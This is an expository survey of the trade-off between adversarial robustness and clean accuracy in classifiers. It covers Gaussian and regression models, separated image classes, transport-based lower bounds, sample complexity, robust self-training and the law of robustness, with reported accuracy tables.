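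The theorem covers adversarial training with unlimited tasks and unlimited examples per task. Its result depends on a number r. For independent features, r is the number of different variances among the features with nonzero mean. For correlated features, r is the number of different variances along the principal axes of the data, excluding axes along which the class means coincide. If the budget is above zero, the trained transformer has the same clean accuracy as the Bayes classifier when r is 1, and lower clean accuracy when r is 2 or more. The two-feature example has r = 2, and every two-class example before it has r = 1.

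The loss at r ≥ 2 occurs because the classifier with the best robust accuracy is not the Bayes classifier, not because training failed or data was short. If the transformer has at least r layers, adversarial training brings it to the best robust accuracy that any classifier can reach on each task. Under the same conditions, ordinary training reaches the best clean accuracy but not the best robust accuracy.

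Kumano also trained ten-layer models on tasks with 100 features and r = 10. With 1,000 examples per task, ordinary training gave 98.4% clean and 45.1% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 94.0% and 77.6%. With ten examples per task, the clean accuracies were about equal, at 84.6% and 84.8%. Transformers with standard attention showed a similar trade-off when distinguishing two kinds of photograph absent from training. On the image collection Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6% and raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. The theorem does not cover these networks or photographs.

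### Linear regression

A regression model faces a trade-off even where a classifier would not. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) assume independent Gaussian features with variance 1. The target y is a weighted sum of these features, with true weights θ₀, plus random noise. The standard risk of a model with weights θ is its mean squared error on clean inputs, and its adversarial risk is its mean squared error after the worst l2 perturbation of size ε.

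The standard risk, s², is the variance of the noise plus ‖θ − θ₀‖². If the model's error on a clean input is e, the adversary can push the prediction a further ε‖θ‖ away from y, so the squared error becomes (|e| + ε‖θ‖)². The average size of a Gaussian error is √(2/π) times s, which gives

adversarial risk = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖s + ε²‖θ‖².

Javanmard and colleagues plot standard and adversarial risk against each other, with one point for each possible θ. The trade-off curve is the set of points where neither risk can fall without the other rising. Every model on it is θ₀ multiplied by some factor no larger than 1. Their plot uses ε = 0.5, in units where the noise variance and the squared length of θ₀ are both 1. According to the formulas, the curve starts at a standard risk of 1.00 and an adversarial risk of 2.05, where θ = θ₀. It ends at 1.23 and 1.76, where θ is about half of θ₀.

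As long as there is noise and the budget is above zero, the most accurate model is never the most robust. Shrinking θ₀ by a small fraction lowers the adversarial risk in proportion to that fraction but raises the standard risk only in proportion to its square. The shrinkage would not change the predictions of a classifier that takes the sign of the weighted sum.

The trade-off also depends on requiring good predictions under the worst perturbation. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the gap between robust and ordinary performance in this regression model vanishes in high dimensions if the model is allowed to predict badly on a small, fixed share of perturbations, but remains for any number of features if the model must handle the worst one.

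Javanmard and colleagues then calculate what adversarial training achieves with n samples and p parameters, when both are large. They fix the test budget at 0.5 and vary the training budget, which gives one curve for each ratio n/p. As n/p grows, these curves converge to the ideal one. Models with 1,000 parameters, trained by gradient descent, closely matched the calculated curves.

The ratio of samples to parameters also determines whether adversarial training raises the standard risk. With fewer samples than parameters, a small or moderate training budget lowers it. With ten times as many samples as parameters, the standard risk barely changes at first, then rises quickly as the training budget grows. This is probably because adversarial training favours small weights, which limits overfitting when data are scarce but adds unnecessary error when they are plentiful. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial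 Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) supports this explanation. It shows that if adversarial training converges in a similar regression model, it converges to the solution of a ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

### What decides whether there is a cost

In all the two-class examples, the best robust classifier is the Bayes classifier for the classes after the adversary has made them as hard to tell apart as its budget allows. Robustness reduces clean accuracy exactly when this classifier differs from the Bayes classifier for the original classes.

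The threshold stays halfway between the classes when they are equally common and moves toward the rarer class otherwise. The weights depend on both the adversary's norm and how the signal is spread across features. When the features have equal variances, an l2 adversary shrinks every mean by the same proportion, which leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. An l-infinity adversary shrinks every mean by the same amount, which preserves the ratios only if all the non-zero means are equally large. A hundred features, each with a mean of 0.2, would therefore show no trade-off under an l-infinity budget of 0.1 if the classes are equally common, even though the signal is spread thinly, but adding one feature with a mean of 2 would create a trade-off.

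Real data rarely have equal variances or equally strong features, so in these models there is usually some trade-off between robustness and accuracy, though it may be small.

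## When one classifier can be both accurate and robust

The Gaussian classes in the models above overlap everywhere, so some inputs always lie close to the boundary between them. If the classes are instead separated by more than twice the budget, one classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove this, measure the separation in four image datasets, and conclude that the trade-off in trained networks comes from the training methods, not the data.

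### A classifier that compares distances

Classes are r-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier in the proof assigns an input to the class with the nearest member.

A picture x of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats, because it belongs to that class, and at distance at least 2r from every other class. If the adversary moves x by less than r, each of these distances changes by less than r, by the triangle inequality. The moved picture is therefore less than r from the class of cats and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. The same holds for every input of every class, so clean and robust accuracy are both 100% at any budget below r.

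Dividing each distance by r gives scores that change at a rate of at most 1/r as the input moves. Functions whose rate of change is bounded near the data are called locally Lipschitz. The same argument applies to a neural network, which also computes a score for each class. If its scores change at a rate of at most 1/r and the correct class leads by at least 2, no perturbation smaller than r can change the answer.

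The classifier resembles the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the closest training example. But it needs the distance to every possible member of a class, not just those in the training set.

### Gaps between image classes

Yang and colleagues computed the l-infinity distance from each image in four datasets to the closest training image with a different label. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Restricted ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset.

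| Collection | Budget ε | Gap needed (2ε) | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They left out a handful of images. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another two are nearly identical but have different labels, one of them clearly wrong. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more are very noisy. Such duplicates break the separation condition, but they hardly matter for the trade-off, because every classifier makes one error on a picture with two labels, whether or not there is an adversary.

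A related calculation, from *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), gives the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given set of images. If two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, the adversary can turn both into the same image, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. For example, if each of two classes has 2,000 images and there are 200 such pairs with no image in common, every classifier gets at least 200 of the 4,000 images wrong, a robust error of at least 5%.

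Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for two equally common classes and a classifier that can take any form, the largest possible set of pairs gives the exact minimum robust error. They express this through optimal transport, the lowest-cost way of moving one distribution onto another. Moving between two points has cost 0 if the adversary can make them identical and 1 otherwise. The total cost equals 1 − 2 × (minimum robust error), and is 0.9 in the example.

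For two CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest possible error under an l-infinity adversary stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. This lower bound is more informative for l2 budgets, where it rises above zero sooner. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than the l2 bound, and their training on CIFAR-10 did not converge at l2 budgets above 1.5.

Later work extended the calculation to more classes, where three or more images can conflict at once. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used the full CIFAR-10 training set. Its lower bound on the error is zero at l2 budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, where the best models with proven robustness had error rates of 60% and 80%. In a smaller test with planes, birds and ships, a network trained for robustness could not get much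 below 60% error at a budget where the optimum was close to zero. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) covers both l2 and l-infinity budgets, with 100 images per class from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In both papers, counting conflicts among three or more classes barely changed the result at moderate budgets, so it is usually enough to count conflicts between pairs.

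### What a finite sample can establish

These figures describe particular images, whereas the separation theorem concerns every image a class could contain. Adding images can shrink the smallest gap but never widen it. The transport bound has a similar bias, because the best classifier for a sample can fit chance features of that sample. On average, the minimum error on a sample is therefore no higher than the minimum error on the underlying distribution, so a bound of zero computed from a sample does not rule out a trade-off.

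The l-infinity distance also makes a gap easy to find, because two CIFAR-10 pictures are more than 0.062 apart if just one of their 3,072 numbers differs by more than 0.062. Almost any two unrelated photographs differ by that much.

The gap depends little on the labels. In an appendix experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, and the smallest gap fell to 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, still more than the 0.062 needed. By the same reasoning, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these images, and the transport bound for the training set is zero. Yet no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy on new images with random labels.

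Yang and colleagues instead take the experiment as evidence that real classes are further apart than random ones, because the smallest gap is larger with the true labels. But the average gap is nearly the same, 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones, so a typical picture is barely closer to its own class than to the others. A classifier that measured l-infinity distances to the training images would probably be inaccurate.

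They acknowledge that they measured only samples. They make the weaker claim that nearly identical images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, and that high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should therefore be possible. This is reasonable for actual photographs. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it for the classes as people see them, because an attack within the usual budget made a few per cent of the test images look like another class to most viewers. But a camera would be unlikely to produce the attacked images, so they may lie outside the distribution.

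### Estimates that assume overlap

Zhang and Sun (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimating that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of only 2/255. The highest robust accuracy proven at the time was 62.84%.

The argument starts by blurring each class by spreading every input evenly over the region the adversary can reach. A robust classifier must be correct throughout that region, so it must also do well on the blurred classes, which overlap at least as much as the originals. In a two-dimensional example with known class densities and a budget of 0.15, blurring raised the lowest possible clean error from 8.54% to 9.24%. Training for proven robustness on this example lowered clean accuracy from 91.23% to 89.66% and raised proven robust accuracy from about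 80% to 84.24%, close to the calculated limit of 85.72%.

The densities are unknown for photographs. Zhang and Sun estimate them by placing a small smooth bump at each image and adding the bumps, so the overlap depends on the width of the bumps as well as on the images. Their final figure also counts as errors all inputs too close to the boundary that is best for the blurred classes, although another classifier could put its boundary elsewhere. The limit seems too low. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classified 73.7% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack at 8/255, four times the budget used for the limit. A stronger attack could reduce that figure, but for the limit to hold, it would have to break many more images with much smaller perturbations.

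Zhang and Sun also answer the separation argument. When several people labelled the same CIFAR-10 images, they disagreed on more than a third of them. If one image can have two labels, the distance between those classes is zero and the theorem no longer applies.

Disagreement over labels does not by itself create a trade-off. Suppose the classes are well separated but 5% of labels are wrong at random. The classifier that compares distances to the original classes then has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, and no classifier can improve on either. A conflict arises only if the most probable label changes within the distance the adversary can move an input, and disagreement among labellers does not measure how often that happens.

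### Trained networks on separated data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training might not find it. Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods for increasing robustness. Gradient regularisation penalises a loss that changes steeply with the input, and locally linear regularisation penalises a loss that curves. The version of robust self-training they used minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary and adversarial losses. TRADES is related to adversarial training, and a larger β puts more weight on robustness. The table gives test accuracy in per cent against an attack of ten gradient steps, with perturbation budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet.

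| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 93.47 | 7.89 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 88.51 | 62.14 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44 | 22.05 | 93.44 | 52.62 |
| Robust self-training (adversarial weight 2) | 83.87 | 41.75 | 91.14 | 81.41 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 90.33 | 82.25 |
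| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 92.27 | 79.90 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 | 46.63 | 90.75 | 82.28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 88.92 | 82.13 |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust network lost more than nine points of clean accuracy. The loss was smaller on Restricted ImageNet, where locally linear regularisation added almost 45 points of accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 points. A stronger attack lowered most of the accuracies under attack by a few points, and lowered that of locally linear regularisation on CIFAR-10 to 14.58%, but the general pattern held. On MNIST, the larger of two networks lost no clean accuracy. TRADES with β = 6 gave it 99.59% clean accuracy and 98.73% under attack, compared with 99.51% and 86.01% after ordinary training.

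The scores of the more robust networks generally changed more slowly around the test images, as the theorem would suggest. On CIFAR-10, the measured rate of change was 426 for the ordinary network, 26 after adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with β = 6. Beyond a certain point, however, lowering the rate further did not help. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 halved the rate, but clean accuracy fell by almost two points and accuracy under attack did not improve.

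Generalisation was the larger problem. The CIFAR-10 network trained with β = 6 correctly classified 98.9% of its training images, and 91.2% of them under attack, but only 48.6% of test images under attack. Yang and colleagues therefore added dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random units of the network during training. Test accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3% under attack and from 84.5% to 84.7% on clean images. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack shrank from 43 percentage points to 26.

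Dropout helped more on SVHN. With β = 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training and robust self-training by less than two points and slightly lowered their accuracy under attack. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

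To check that networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, Yang and colleagues also trained some on the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack, so a network of this kind has enough capacity to get those images right. But this doesn't show whether any method could find such a solution from the training images alone.

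The experiments support part of the conclusion that the methods are at fault. If dropout can improve clean and robust accuracy together, the losses measured without it were larger than necessary. The remaining nine points on CIFAR-10 could come from poor methods, too few images or overlap between the classes, and the measured gaps are too weak a test to rule out overlap. Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, it may be very hard to learn. Yang and colleagues cite a task constructed by Bubeck and others in which an accurate classifier is easy to compute but one that is also robust is much harder to find.

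### Classes that meet at a boundary

The October 2026 theorem of Morris and colleagues applies when there is no gap. It limits how far the boundary of the most robust two-class classifier can be from the Bayes boundary, where the classes are equally probable. The distance is at most C₁ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most C₀√ε if it may have corners.

Robust error is roughly clean error plus ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of inputs along it. The most robust classifier therefore shortens the boundary where doing so adds little clean error. At a corner in two dimensions, rounding off the tip on a scale r shortens the boundary by a length proportional to r, which reduces the boundary term by about εr. It also misclassifies an area of about r², but the class densities there differ only by about r, so clean error rises by about r³. The reduction and the increase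 are equal when r is about √ε, so a boundary with corners can move further than a smooth one.

To convert these distances into error rates, let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the share of inputs in that class. Wherever a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, its excess error is the difference between p₁ and p₀. This difference is zero on the Bayes boundary and at most Ls at a small distance s from it, for some slope L. If the classifiers disagree only within a distance t of a boundary with surface area S, adding up both sides gives

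excess clean error ≤ about S·L·t².

With t = C₁ε, the loss of clean accuracy is of order ε². With t = C₀√ε, the loss is at most of order ε, and about ε^1.5 for a single rounded corner in two dimensions.

For a smooth, flat boundary one can also calculate the shift itself. Moving the boundary slightly toward class 0 protects the class 1 inputs at a distance ε on one side and exposes the class 0 inputs at a distance ε on the other. At the optimum these effects cancel, so p₁ at the first distance equals p₀ at the second. For small ε this gives

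shift ≈ ε × (slope of p₀ + p₁) / (slope of p₁ − p₀),

in the direction where inputs are sparser. If the total density is level across the boundary, as it is between two equally common Gaussian classes with equal variances, the boundary stays where it is.

In Dobriban and colleagues' Gaussian example with a rare class, the trade-off is slight for small budgets, where the shift is about 0.69ε. The loss of clean accuracy is 2.5 points at ε = 0.5, but by their formulas it is only about 0.04 points at ε = 0.1. The gain in robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is also about 0.04 points, although the attack lowers the Bayes classifier's accuracy by 1.6 points. Most of the damage from an attack with a small budget is therefore unavoidable.

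### Conditions and constants

Morris and colleagues assume that the class densities are continuous and never both zero at the same point. Near the Bayes boundary, the densities may not change arbitrarily fast, and their difference must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The bounds hold within any bounded region and for any norm, though what counts as a smooth boundary depends on the norm. These conditions exclude r-separated classes, because both densities are zero in the gap between the classes. Any boundary inside that gap is equally accurate on clean inputs, so there is no single Bayes boundary to compare with.

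The constant C₁ is proportional to the number of features d, and it increases as the densities cross at a shallower angle. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual perturbation budget, dε is about 96, but two images can be at most 1 apart in l-infinity distance. The bound therefore doesn't restrict where the robust boundary lies unless the other factors in C₁ are below about 0.01. So the dependence on ε alone is no evidence that robustness sacrifices little accuracy on photographs.

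A second version of the theorem covers training on a finite sample. It assumes that both classes occur everywhere in the region, and for smooth boundaries it requires slightly more than ε^(−2d) examples. With the CIFAR-10 values, that is more than 10^9000. Far fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover training sets of realistic size.

### Consistency with the impossibility examples

Morris and colleagues present their theorem as a complement to results on simple classifiers, such as Nakkiran's. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier on its distribution, as the proof given earlier shows, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a theorem about linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier therefore cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness on that distribution.

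The separation theorem does not apply to that distribution because the Gaussian features can take any value in either class and the strong feature x₁ is sometimes wrong. Yang and colleagues add that the impossibility result holds only for budgets of at least 2η, whereas the usual budgets for images are much smaller than the gaps they measured.

The theorem of Morris and colleagues does not strictly apply either, since x₁ takes only two values and so has no density. Adding a little noise to x₁ would fix this without changing the example much, and the two results would still be compatible. In the example with 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, the Bayes classifier changes its answer when the average of the weak features passes about −0.005 or +0.005, depending on x₁. A typical input has an average of 0.03 on the correct side, so shifting every weak feature by 0.035 is enough to reach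 the boundary. More than 99% of inputs lie within 0.06 of the boundary.

The classifier that uses only x₁ disagrees with the Bayes classifier mainly on inputs where x₁ is wrong, and these typically lie about 0.025 from the Bayes boundary. The two classifiers are therefore close, by the measure of Morris and colleagues, where most of the data lie, at less than half the budget. Their clean accuracies still differ by five percentage points and their robust accuracies by more than 90, because almost all inputs are that close to the boundary.

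## Too little data or too small a model

More data cannot remove the trade-off on the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues studied. On other distributions, an accurate and robust classifier exists, but the learner has too few examples to find it or uses a model too simple to represent it.

### Robustness takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of examples needed for clean and robust accuracy when the data come from two equally common Gaussian classes. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 in the first class, the opposite mean in the second, and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that used the true signs of the first class's means as weights would almost never be wrong, even against an l-infinity adversary with a budget of 0.5, which can at most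 halve each mean.

A learner with a single example can use that example, multiplied by its label, as the weights. Each weight is then the correct sign plus noise. On a new input, the weighted sum averages about 10,000 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. The noise in the weights has little effect on clean accuracy because it is independent of the noise in the new input, so the products of the two mostly cancel.

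An adversary's changes don't cancel out, because the adversary moves each feature against its weight, whether the weight reflects the class or only noise. The weights' magnitudes add up to about 40,700, so an adversary with a budget of 0.5 can lower the weighted sum of the features by more than 20,000, and robust accuracy is close to zero. If the learner averages ten examples, the magnitudes add up to only about 15,000. The adversary can then remove about 7,500 of the 10,000, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

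The difference grows with the number of features d. When the noise grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm's expected robust accuracy is barely above the one half that guessing achieves.

The proof treats the class means as random. The learner estimates the means from a few examples, and the adversary shifts each class toward the other by exactly that estimate. The learner knows nothing about the difference that remains between the classes. The attack fits within the budget because, with so few examples, the best estimate is close to zero in every feature.

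The difference can remain even when the classes are well separated. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, consider classes in d dimensions that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, even under attack. For any learning algorithm, some distribution of this kind leaves an expected robust error of at least order d/n after n examples, although a standard method has a clean error of order 1/n. If the gap between the classes exceeds what the adversary's budget requires by a fixed margin, a robust error of order 1/n is also possible. These results are for linear classifiers, so they don't show how many photographs a network would need to exploit the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured.

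Image networks show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it classified almost all the training images correctly under attack. On test images, it had about 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy. They also trained networks on random subsets of three image collections. Reaching a given robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same clean accuracy, and on SVHN clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

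### How correct examples can raise clean error

A shortage of examples explains low robust accuracy, but it does not yet explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues varied the training set size to see when this happens. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they used few images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they used many. They attribute the gain to perturbed copies acting as extra data, which helps only while data are scarce. The regression model of Javanmard and colleagues behaves the same way.

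With the full training sets, the loss depended strongly on the budget. The table gives their test accuracies in per cent for l-infinity adversaries.

| Collection and budget | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31 | 99.36 | 95.05 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.31 | 98.99 | 92.86 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31 | 97.37 | 89.92 |
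| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20 | 79.57 | 41.93 |

Raghunathan and colleagues find that correctly labelled perturbed examples can do harm, and their simplest case is a linear regression with three features and no noise. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The features are independent with mean zero, x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 9. The adversary may add c(1, 1, −1) to the features for any c between −1 and 1. This changes x₁ and x₃ by equal and opposite amounts, so the target stays the same and the true weights have zero error with or without an adversary.

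The learner has one example, the input (0, 0, 1) with target 1. Many weight vectors fit it, and the learner picks the one with the smallest l2 norm, (0, 0, 1). This model gives x₁ zero weight, so its mean squared error on clean inputs is the variance of x₁, which is 1. The adversary can add 1 to the size of every error, which raises the mean squared error to 3.6 if x₁ is Gaussian.

Now the learner adds a perturbed copy of its example, (1, 1, 0), whose target is still 1. To fit both examples, it needs first and second weights that add up to 1, and the shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The adversary can no longer change the prediction, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But x₂, which is irrelevant to the target, now has a weight of 0.5. Adding the perturbed example lowers the robust error from 3.6 to 2.5 but raises the clean error from 1 to 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5.

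The harm comes from choosing the shortest weight vector among those that fit the data. Length counts all weights equally, but an error in the weight of x₂ adds nine times as much to the clean error as an equal error in the weight of x₁. If x₁ and x₂ had equal variance, the same perturbed example would halve the clean error. Three suitable examples would determine all the weights and remove the problem.

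This explanation implies that the loss of clean accuracy should shrink with more training data, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues saw the loss appear only as the training set grew, which seems to contradict this. Both findings could be right, because Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Min and others in which, for a weak adversary, the loss first grows with the number of examples and then shrinks to zero. Neither experiment shows that the loss on CIFAR-10 would reach zero, since the training set has only 50,000 images.

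### Robust self-training

In the regression example, the learner lacked information about how much each feature varies, which it could have obtained from inputs without labels. Robust self-training uses such inputs in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use its predictions as labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model for robustness on both sets.

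*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier version of Raghunathan and colleagues' work, explains that the new model imitates the ordinary one over more of the distribution while becoming robust.

With unlimited unlabelled inputs, the regression example has an exact solution. The new model must fit the labelled example and be unaffected by the adversary's changes, so its first two weights, a and b, still add up to 1. Among such models, the learner now picks the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model (0, 0, 1). This means minimising a² + 9b², which gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

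| Training | Weights | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| With the perturbed example | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this works in general for linear regression without noise. The resulting model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error.

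The method also removes most of the need for labels in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with enough unlabelled inputs, high robust accuracy takes only as many labels as moderate clean accuracy. The predicted labels can be wrong fairly often because a linear classifier depends only on the direction of the average of the labelled inputs. Wrong labels make this average shorter, but with enough inputs it still points in nearly the right direction.

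For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to select 500,000 unlabelled images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, that Raghunathan and colleagues report at a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training | None | 87.3 | 45.8 |
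| TRADES | None | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Both robust methods gained at least four points of clean accuracy and more than seven under attack, so a large part of the loss measured with 50,000 images was avoidable. Ordinary training also gained from the extra images, so the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks trained on the same data narrowed by less, from 7.9 to 4.6 points for one method and from 11.2 to 6.7 for the other. The theorem for linear regression implies no loss at all, so it does not fully describe these networks.

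In robust training on SVHN, most of the benefit of extra data came from the images rather than their labels. At an attack budget of 4/255, training on the 73,000 core images gave 94.7% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under attack. Adding 531,000 images without their labels raised these figures to 97.1% and 86.0%, and restoring the true labels added only 0.4 points to each. On CIFAR-10, training with 8,000 labels and the unlabelled images gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images. The gain therefore depends on new inputs, which is probably why robust self-training didn't close the gap for Yang and colleagues, who used only the labelled images.

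### Classifiers that are too simple

In Nakkiran's first example, the obstacle is the form of the classifier, and unlimited data would not help. Every feature is +1 or −1 and equals the label with probability 0.51, independently of the others. The adversary has an l-infinity budget of 0.5. The classifier adds up k of the features and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. With k = 1, clean and robust accuracy are both 51%. With k = 3, clean accuracy rises to 51.5%, but the classifier withstands the adversary only if all three features match the label, so robust accuracy falls to 13.3%. Clean accuracy reaches 99% at about k = 13,500, where robust accuracy is practically zero.

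For all classifiers of this kind, Nakkiran proves that

robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ is a positive constant that depends on the budget but not on the number of features. Equivalently, robust accuracy is at most (clean error)^γ. The reason is that both quantities change exponentially with k. The clean error is at least 0.49^k, the probability that all k features are wrong. The robust accuracy is at most e^(−ck) for some constant c, because the average of the k features must exceed 0.5 when its expected value is only 0.02. The inequality is for weights of 0 and 1, but Nakkiran also shows that every linear classifier has a robust error above some fixed level, however many features there are.

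Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before classifying removes the trade-off. The adversary cannot change the sign of any feature, so rounding recovers the original input exactly, and the classifier's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy.

Schmidt and colleagues studied the same type of distribution and found that rounding also removes the need for extra data. They tested this on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. A fixed first layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness, even though it reduced the range of functions the network could represent. The improvement therefore came from a suitable form of classifier rather than a larger one. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, a similar layer made no significant difference.

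In Nakkiran's second example, a robust classifier must do far more than rounding. The input is a random string of bits and one small extra feature. The label is a complicated function of the bits, and the extra feature reveals it directly. A simple classifier can be right every time by reading that feature. But an adversary can erase the feature, so a robust classifier must compute the function from the bits. For some functions, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of bits. A perfect robust classifier therefore exists, but no classifier of practical size is nearly as accurate under attack.

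Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use nearly the same construction to prove a result about data. They choose the function at random, so a learner can know its value only for bit strings that appeared in training. When the input has 22 bits and one small feature, a training set of 50,000 examples covers only about 1% of the possible strings. Every learner's average robust accuracy is then below 51%, although clean accuracy can still be 100%. Each additional bit doubles the number of examples needed, so the requirement grows much faster than the √d in the Gaussian model. However, the task is very artificial, because knowing one input's label doesn't help predict the labels of similar inputs.

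### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) relates the number of parameters to smoothness, without constructing a special task. A model's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples, each with d features, more closely than the noise would allow if the model had learned only the true pattern. Then its Lipschitz constant is, up to logarithmic factors, at least of order

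√(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n examples, but a smooth fit needs about nd, where d is the number of features. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 features, a smooth fit needs about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. The theorem assumes that the parameters have bounded size and that the inputs are spread out roughly like Gaussian data. Photographs probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower the number of parameters needed.

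The law gives a necessary condition for a smooth fit to noisy training data. It does not guarantee that a large model will be smooth or establish how the model behaves on new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke posed that connection as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for regression with squared error. A smooth model that fits the noise has low error on its training examples even after small perturbations, but no model can predict the noise in new examples. Its robust error must therefore be much higher in testing than in training. The class of smooth functions, however, is too limited for such a large gap to persist as the number of examples grows. More and colleagues conclude that the Lipschitz constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d).

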